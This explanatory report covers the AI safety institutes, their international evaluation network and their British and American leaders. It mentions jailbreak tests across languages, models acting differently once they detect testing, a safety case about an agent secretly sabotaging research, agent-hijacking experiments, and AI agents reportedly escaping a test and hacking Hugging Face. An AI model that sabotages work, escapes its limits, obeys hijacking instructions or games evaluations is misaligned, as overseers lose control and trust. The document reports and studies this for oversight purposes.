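# Who leads the national AI safety institutes and their international network

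## What the institutes and their network are, and what their heads do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises the state. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether it refuses a dangerous request as reliably in Swahili as in English. Official names vary. The British body has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025, the American one dropped "safety" from its name the same year, and in the European Union the AI Office has this role.

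The UK launched the first institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which its government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the summit's declaration, 29 signatories, including China, promised to study the risks of advanced AI together. Governments lacked their own evidence about these risks. Rachovitsa (2025) explains in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that companies' tests of their own models were not enough for proper oversight, so states needed credible evaluations from outside the laboratories. By May 2024, as the Atlantic Council noted, the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the EU had set up an AI office with a safety unit.

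Most of these bodies cannot order a company to do anything. Kim Myuhng-joo, the first director of South Korea's institute, promised at its opening "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it also enforces the AI Act.

### Who decides what

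The top posts at these bodies have similar titles but different powers. A chair, often someone from outside the civil service, sets direction and represents the institute but does not run it day to day. The director, called executive director in some countries, runs the institute and is responsible for its staff and budget, so decisions about hiring, what to test and what to publish normally start with the director. A chief scientist or chief technology officer leads the research or technical work under the director, and shapes the research agenda but does not control the budget. An acting or interim head fills the top post until a permanent head takes over. Each institute belongs to a host body, which is a ministry, agency, university or research centre.

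These are working definitions. The institutes never agreed on common ones, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) refers only in general terms to the "leadership" of each institute or office. The limits of a head's role become clear when a minister or host body intervenes.

Ministers retain control of the institutes' mandates. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the American centre to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the centre's host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents even its international work as following "Secretary Lutnick's direction". In Britain, according to Rachovitsa, a former Technology Secretary questioned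 whether the institute's staff should be studying freedom of expression, bias or discrimination at all, although on paper the research agenda appears to be the director's decision.

Host bodies have their own ways of influencing the institutes. Rachovitsa also reports that NIST told scientists who partner with the American centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The UK and Singapore institutes publish on their own websites, while the Canadian institute's paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* appeared on the site of ISED, Canada's industry ministry. The Canadian institute therefore relies on the ministry to publish its work, though this doesn't prove that the ministry edits the text.

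### From the Seoul statement to the Seoul meeting

Governments formally backed the idea of linking the institutes at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. On 21 May 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, launched the network at the summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

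The list of members changed before the first meeting. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) points out that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took part only through the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed. The members are still the ten founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

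The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's founding meeting, which opened in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The US AI Safety Institute became the first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), so no individual held the title. The members agreed on four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries) and left the details of governance for later discussion. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual imagery and impersonation.

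Within three months the Network's survival was in some doubt. Kim said that the uncertainty might last a few more months, but that members had held every event they had planned around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and had agreed to meet next in Vancouver (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*). This was one of a series of interviews he gave to the regulatory news service MLex. Much of what outsiders know about the Network's closed discussions in 2025 comes from those interviews, although Kim spoke as head of the Korean institute and not as an officer of the Network.

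The Vancouver meeting took place in July 2025 alongside a large machine-learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) published a photograph of nine representatives, including Kim, Akiko Murakami of Japan, Lam Kwok Yan of Singapore, Lucilla Sioli of the EU and Oliver Ilott of the UK. The Network's leadership and name both came up at the meeting. Kim said in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) that the UK would take over the leadership from the US after November, and that some members had blocked a proposal to change the name.

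The group still adopted the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting the American centre hosted in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK became its "Network Coordinator". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, does not mention a chair, so the leadership passed to Britain under a more modest title. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the UK institute, spoke for the Network that week. Beaumont said the focus would be on "supporting partners to develop rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI."

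The coordinator seems mostly to handle drafting and follow-up. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published after the San Diego meeting, UK AISI committed to leading the effort to turn the members' shared lessons into detailed guidance during 2026. Neither British document gives the coordinator any authority over another member's tests or staff. The US also remained visible in the Network. In a February 2026 statement, NIST credited the American centre with founding the Network and promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" within it.

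Members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In July they met in Seoul, again beside a machine-learning conference, and released their first joint guidance. They agreed to focus next on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Membership has held steady since, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still counted ten institutes in November in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The UK institute's role as coordinator is less certain, because it described that role as one for 2026 and did not mention 2027.

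### Three joint tests and a guidance document

The members' main practical work together has been three joint testing exercises. Experts from the US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first, a pilot finished in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes up things that the text it was given does not support. The main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the results, which is a problem if ten governments hope to rely on one another's findings.

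Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model out of its safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and people then checked the grades.

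*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, generally within 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest safeguard in every language. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model would sometimes open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. The automatic grader was useful as a first pass but still needed human oversight, especially where the harm was subtle. These results are indicative at best, because they come from a single run per language and most languages had only a few people checking.

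The third exercise, which the members published in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. For the Singapore strand, the organisers used English and eight other languages, and France and South Korea ran variations, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Drawing on the second exercise, the organisers also used two grading models instead of one.

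The US played a smaller part as the series went on. Rachovitsa writes that it stayed out of the second and third exercises, whereas Adan and colleagues say it missed only the third. Vij and colleagues name no American participants in the second, which supports Rachovitsa's account. On either account, Singapore led the tests alongside the UK, even though the US chaired the Network in the first half of 2025.

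The Network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses. NAAIMES is the Network's abbreviation of its new name. The guidance covers tests that software can grade, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test, not building one. Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure. They should then check that the test measures this and isn't "saturated", meaning so easy for current models that it no longer separates the best ones.

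Much of the rest concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until the score goes up and then reports that score, the result is misleading. The Network recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful to explore with, roughly 70 to 80 per cent to tune the prompts on, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. It also recommends that evaluators keep full logs and check them for problems, such as a model looking up the answers online or behaving differently because it has detected that it is being tested.

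### Why "safety" left the name

The UK government said the change reflected the Network's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology. Kim similarly cited the need to realign priorities with rapid advances in AI. But Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, added that the change followed "UK-led calls" to drop the old label.

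Rachovitsa had already judged the new name more harshly in November 2025, a few weeks before it was adopted, when other members had turned the proposal down. She saw it as part of a political retreat. Britain and the US had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names that year, and she thought both were narrowing their work to security, the defence of systems against malicious actors, at the expense of harms such as discrimination. Against them, she quoted the head of the Korean institute, who said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

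The order of events supports her account of where the change came from. The two governments renamed their own institutes, proposed the same for the Network, lost in July and succeeded in December, just as Britain took over. It is harder to say whether the work changed along with the name. Measurement was always central to it, and the first joint test, under the old name, included plain academic knowledge. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Kim himself had said in October that the institutes were moving from hypothetical threats towards malicious use. But the 2026 guidance is mostly about capabilities. It leaves out tests of how a model is inclined to behave and adversarial testing of safeguards, which was a major part of the second joint exercise. The Network may cover these in later documents, but until it does, the critics have a point about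 the published guidance as well as the name.

### Kenya and India

Kenya is an example of a Network member whose representatives are hard to identify. Adan and colleagues call the member body "Kenya's AI Safety Institute", but the announcements from San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul name no Kenyan head, and Kenya is missing from the Australian department's list of those present in Vancouver. The closest thing to named representatives is a group of four contributors to the second joint test, Angela Kinuthia, Jean Wangari, Michael Michie and Stephanie Kasaon, who are probably the Kenyan team. Vij and colleagues do not sort their contributors by country, but they list these four together, without titles, between the Japanese and Korean names.

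The Kenyans' work is better documented than their leadership. They annotated answers in Kiswahili for the second exercise. For the third, they built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself, and they argue that contributing to a test is different from having the authority and equipment to conduct one. They relied on documents, which cannot show what Kenya could do alone.

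Rachovitsa lists India among the countries that have set up an institute, and the Network held one of its meetings at an Indian summit, but India is not a member. India did not sign the Seoul statement, but that can't fully explain its absence, since Kenya is a member and didn't sign either. The mission statement sets no criteria for admission. It describes the founders as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which is broad enough that Australia could be represented in Vancouver by its industry department and contribute to the 2026 guidance through an Australian AI Safety Institute. Membership belongs to governments, and having an institute is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The Indian institute's standing is also disputed within India, where the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece in October 2026 headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*.

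## The chair, directors and chief scientists of the UK institute

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair before the UK institute had its present form or name. Three directors have run it since. One came from Downing Street, one from the intelligence services, and one had worked in both political advice and start-ups. The institute's best-known researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

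### Ian Hogarth and the Frontier AI Taskforce

Hogarth was already a public critic of the AI industry when the government hired him. He had co-founded Songkick, a concert-listings service, then invested in AI start-ups and co-written the annual *State of AI Report*. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a system that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He argued that a handful of companies were racing to build one with almost no democratic oversight, that very few of their researchers worked on keeping it under control, and that governments would probably not take the risk seriously until there was a catastrophe. He proposed that researchers do the most dangerous work only in a sealed, high-security facility, which he called the Island, and that all other attempts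 to build God-like AI be illegal.

Two months later, in June 2023, the government made him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. He had £100 million to start with and reported to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary. The government did not adopt his proposal for the Island. The taskforce could study models and advise ministers, but it couldn't stop anyone from building them.

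Hogarth's investments were an obvious problem, since he would be testing the products of companies in which he might own shares. The government introduced safeguards, under which he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or safety tools for them. This addressed the most direct conflict, but it did not cover all AI investments, and selling personal shares does not change what an investor's fund owns.

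The same difficulty arose in 2026 with another technology investor in public office. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the state's agency for high-risk research. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford did not run the institute, but his case shows why the terms of an outside appointment matter both before it starts and after it ends.

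Hogarth's main achievement at the taskforce was recruitment. He wrote in its first progress report that the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. He brought in Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor of machine learning, as research director, and set up an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, also sat on the board, so the link with the security services began before the institute had "security" in its name. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

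Hogarth is probably still chair, but the official announcements of autumn 2026 do not confirm it. In September the government appointed a vice-chair, which implies that there is a chair, but the announcement does not mention him. In November the institute sent a letter to the Prime Minister in the names of its directors, and his name was not included.

### Three directors

Ollie Ilott was the founding director. According to his official biography, he had led the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office, and before that the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce. He joined the civil service in 2017 to work on Brexit. He knew how to run a unit inside government, which complemented Hogarth's ability to attract scientists and speak in public.

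In August 2025 Ilott became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then hosted the institute. He continued to oversee the institute from this more senior post and also took on "AI opportunities", so one official was responsible for both the promotion of AI and the body that studied its dangers. A year later, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he would lead a new unit at the centre of government. This AI Taskforce is meant to drive the government's overall AI strategy, including growth and the use of AI in public services, and is not a revival of Hogarth's taskforce.

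Adam Beaumont took over from Ilott as interim director in autumn 2025. He had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and, according to his biography, *Adam Beaumont*, had also led an AI research laboratory and provided crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. The institute confirmed his appointment only after journalists asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The change is usually dated to October 2025, but he probably started in September, because Transformer put his arrival in the same month as a technology agreement that the US and UK governments signed on 18 September.

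Transformer predicted that the choice would cement the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont was more cautious about the future than Hogarth had been in his essay. He said that nobody knows what AI will look like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that the institute should "resist false certainty" and build evidence that would let a government act proportionately. He wanted the institute to last for decades. He represented the Network in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. He stayed in the post for less than a year.

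Henry de Zoete, the first permanent director since Ilott, took over in August 2026, when Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI and, according to UK Tech News' *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, played a key role in setting up the institute. He also founded Look After My Bills, which went through the American start-up programme Y Combinator in 2018. His background is closer to Hogarth's than to Ilott's, so he does not fit neatly into the usual pattern of an outside chair and a career official as director. The government did not publish an account of how it had chosen between candidates for either his appointment or Beaumont's.

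Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he had been with the institute from the beginning, although UK Tech News presented him as a new arrival from DSIT. He was head of safety in the original taskforce and later deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. He therefore has more experience of the institute's work than his director, and the institute now refers to them jointly as its "Directors".

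### Who hosts the institute now

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, broke up DSIT and shared out its work. Responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). UK Tech News was therefore right to call DSIT "a now scrapped department", although the institute's website still describes the institute as part of it.

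The website is out of date. The fact sheet only announced a future move, but later documents are consistent with the transfer having happened. The Cabinet Office published the institute's next senior appointment in September, and Onwurah addressed her letter that month to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The move puts the institute closer to the Prime Minister. It also puts the institute in the same part of government as the people responsible for spreading AI through the public sector, which could make an unwelcome test result more awkward.

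### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025 and announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. Hogarth backed the change and said security had been the focus from the start.

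He had a point about the early work, since in 2023 the taskforce was testing whether AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But besides relabelling that work, Kyle had publicly ruled out a subject while he was a minister, which is the kind of intervention that Rachovitsa criticised. The new name also described the rest of the research poorly. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still listed alignment and control, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend and on containing them if they don't. It also featured a large experimental study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*.

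In the page's main item, the institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. Recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so governments now have less time to prepare between when a dangerous ability first appears and when everyone can use it.

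### Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, is the institute's leading figure on alignment. He worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, then led a DeepMind team on supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. His best-known idea is debate, which he proposed with Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that honest answers win even when the judge could not find them alone.

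Irving joined the institute as a research director in early 2024 and later became chief scientist. The announcements of August and September 2026 do not mention him, so he is probably still chief scientist. Much of his work there has been on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe in a given setting. In 2025 he published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* with Marie Buhl and two other colleagues. The paper uses the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might secretly sabotage that research.

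The argument has four steps: the developers train the agent until it is good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and it is used where a few errors do no great harm. Each step could fail. The second is perhaps the hardest to establish, because a system could learn to win over the judge without being honest. Irving and his co-authors presented the gaps as open research problems, which suggests that he takes deception by advanced AI seriously enough to plan for it but doesn't think anyone has a finished solution.

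In her Oxford doctorate, Jade Leung studied how states, companies and researchers had struggled for control of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and used that history to predict who would govern AI. She helped build the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based at Oxford, and became governance lead at OpenAI. She left in 2023 for the new British body, where she was chief technology officer.

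Her views are clearest in papers she co-wrote just before the move. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Leung and many colleagues argued that developers should test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking or manipulation, and whether it is inclined to use them. Developers should use the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. The institute's programme looks much like this, except that its results do not determine any decision by themselves.

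In August 2025 Leung replaced Clifford as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and kept her post at the institute. She reported directly to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, and to Kyle, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). This gave her direct access to the Prime Minister, which Beaumont, her senior at the institute, did not automatically have through his job. It also left the institute without a full-time technology chief.

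The adviser's job also covered much more than safety. When Leung gave it up, Narayan thanked her for an AI deal with Ukraine and for AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. Leung left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Ilott's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Her influence now comes through advice, and others make the day-to-day decisions about research. The government promised a new adviser "in due course" but did not name a new chief technology officer.

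### Staff and money

The institute grew from that single researcher in June 2023 to more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. By October 2026 it had "over 100", including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The latter figure leaves out policy and administrative staff.

The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, after an initial £100 million. In November 2026, the government said the Budget had added £500 million to an earlier £200 million. These sums are not the institute's budget, because they also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much would go to testing AI models.

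### The argument over powers

By autumn 2026, people who admired the institute were asking whether it needed statutory backing. In early September, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough, after AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In October, Ros Taylor asked in The House magazine whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" (Taylor, 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute*). She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with the US and China as they developed more powerful agents, but that it was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

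The institute has no legal right to see models and depends on companies to share them before release. In September the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) concluded in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute could no longer take it for granted.

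They also defended the institute, calling it "highly effective" and pointing to dozens of vulnerabilities it had found in models before release. The institute has drawn skilled people into government on lower salaries than companies pay, and other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. To address the weakness, they proposed making the institute less dependent on early access. For example, it could help set standards for private firms that test AI, and study how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They warned against stretching its technical staff too thinly.

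In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's "invaluable work" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and credited voluntary cooperation with making it possible. But they pointed out that cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, incident reporting, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. They listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release.

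The case for a legal right of access is weaker than it looks. Most leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee acknowledged, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But in September the obstacle was a request from the US government, and a British law would have left the companies to choose between obeying it and complying with that request.

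Better access would not stop a company from releasing a model that the institute had judged dangerous. It would only mean that the government knew more about the danger. Somebody needs the authority to act, but it needn't be the institute. The committee wanted the government to decide how much risk was acceptable and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. Keeping the testers separate from the regulator might also preserve some of the openness that companies have shown them. Anderljung, Leung and colleagues took a similar position in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), before Leung entered government. They called self-regulation by industry an important first step and argued that governments would also have to ensure compliance, perhaps through licences or a supervisor with powers of enforcement.

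### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he had the letter published the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models, which the directors said was already speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

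Burnham read their main conclusion aloud that afternoon to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair other Commons committees. The directors, both serving officials, believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This is close to Hogarth's worry of 2023, but it is worded more carefully and draws on three years of testing. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*; Liam Byrne chairs the committee that had reported on AI safety earlier that month.

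The letter probably did not surprise Burnham. He told the MPs that he had taken considerable advice beforehand, and he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. The letter seems to be part of a prepared change of policy, but its contents are still serious.

His reply was mostly about international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails": people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked the institute to publish details of new international standards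 before the G20 meeting in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

None of this gave the institute the powers the MPs had been discussing. Burnham suggested to the committee that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories, but his government asked the companies to cooperate and announced no law requiring it. The legislation it did promise, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers the defences of essential services and data centres, not the testing of AI models. Byrne pressed him on whether the companies would follow his principles, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories were worried too and had told him that intervention was needed. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubted that the timetable would hold, given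 the Prime Minister's first four months in office.

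## The directors of the US institute and its successors

Congress has never established the US institute in law. Its director has no fixed term and serves only as long as the administration wants. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, stayed for a year. The Trump administration chose two successors in the spring of 2026. One left within a week and the other within three months. Since July, the head of NIST, which hosts the institute, has filled in as director.

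### Elizabeth Kelly

Kelly came to the institute from the White House, where she had been a special assistant to President Biden for economic policy. She worked on his October 2023 executive order on AI, mainly the domestic parts, such as competition, privacy and worker protections. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, made her director in February 2024. Like Ilott in Britain, she knew how government worked and relied on others for the science.

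Kelly's main achievement was to get the institute access to unreleased models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised to let its staff examine major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. According to NIST (2026), such agreements also let testers share results confidentially with the companies, and waive the terms of service so that staff can try to break a model's safeguards. The agreements are voluntary and gave Kelly no power to delay a release.

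Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. Kelly announced her departure in early February, writing that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill. About two weeks later, news broke of a plan to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). The plan targeted employees still on probation, including most of the institute's staff, who were recent hires. NIST had no permanent director at the time. Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had praised the agency's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

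Kelly then joined Anthropic, where she led "beneficial deployments", the company's work on socially useful applications of AI. The move raises a common worry about officials who join companies they have dealt with. There is no sign that she favoured Anthropic while in office, and OpenAI signed its agreement at the same time. But a connection with Anthropic would matter a great deal to the next person chosen as permanent director.

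### Paul Christiano and the other leaders under Biden

Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in April 2024, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models. He was already one of the best-known researchers in the field. He, Irving and Amodei had proposed debate as a safety technique, and he was the lead author of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which helped establish the method later used to turn language models into usable chatbots.

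In that method, a person watches two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and the system then trains to score well with that model. Christiano and his co-authors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The weakness is that the system learns to do whatever looks good to the person judging it. Much of Christiano's later research, including his work on debate, was about what to do when people can no longer judge well.

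He had also published unusually specific estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In an April 2023 blog post, *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46 per cent includes both AI takeover and other disasters. He told readers to treat the numbers as very rough, with "0.5 significant figures".

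These views, and his links to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing human extinction, drew opposition within NIST before he arrived. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared for the agency's objectivity and complained that his hiring had been rushed. Raimondo appointed him anyway, and said that she had selected the best people in their fields. Her response addressed doubts about his competence, but the staff were mainly worried that someone with strong prior beliefs about catastrophe would decide what the agency measured. Still, any leading expert on extreme risks would probably have had opinions about them.

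It is unclear when Christiano left. NIST introduced only one person from the centre in its March 2026 presentation, the chief of staff, Andrew Kane.

The rest of Kelly's senior team came mostly from government and universities. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, came from the University of Southern California and had managed research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, moved from another part of the Commerce Department. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was a senior adviser. Mark Latonero, who led international engagement, had worked on AI policy at the White House.

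### A new name and a narrower mandate

Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

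The centre lost the word "safety" from its name a few months after the British institute did, along with any broad brief to study AI's effects on society. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework that Tabassi had helped write. The centre gained a role in the competition with China, and by March 2026 its aims included spreading American AI abroad, tracking Chinese developers' progress and testing whether their models repeated Communist Party positions.

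Much of the technical work continued, at least for a while, even when a director lost the job. In January 2025 the institute had published experiments on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Under the new name, staff used a replica of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, to compare how easily attackers could hijack American and Chinese models. The centre also kept testing for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and chaired a taskforce that brought the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others into that work.

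It is harder to establish who ran the centre between June 2025 and April 2026. NIST's slides from the end of that period list Kane but no director. As chief of staff, he probably handled much of the daily administration, but that position does not normally come with a director's authority.

### Collin Burns

The administration's first choice for permanent director was Collin Burns, a researcher with a background similar to Christiano's. At OpenAI, Burns had led a 2023 study of "weak-to-strong generalisation", which tested whether a weaker supervisor can get good work out of a stronger AI system. He and his colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a much less capable model and found that it often outperformed that model. The result offered some hope that people might one day supervise systems cleverer than themselves. Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024.

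That last job was a serious liability by April 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Burns was out of the post by Thursday 23 April.

There are two accounts of what happened. In the Washington Post's, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on the Monday and the White House forced him out on the Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior figures had not known about his selection in advance. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, summarised the Post's story slightly differently, saying the White House acted once it "realized" where he had worked.

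The Commerce Department made the decision to replace Burns sound more routine. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Burns but chose someone else while he was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked him and said that the department had decided to go in another direction. The Daily Signal later amended Mitchell's article, which had originally said that Burns would leave the centre.

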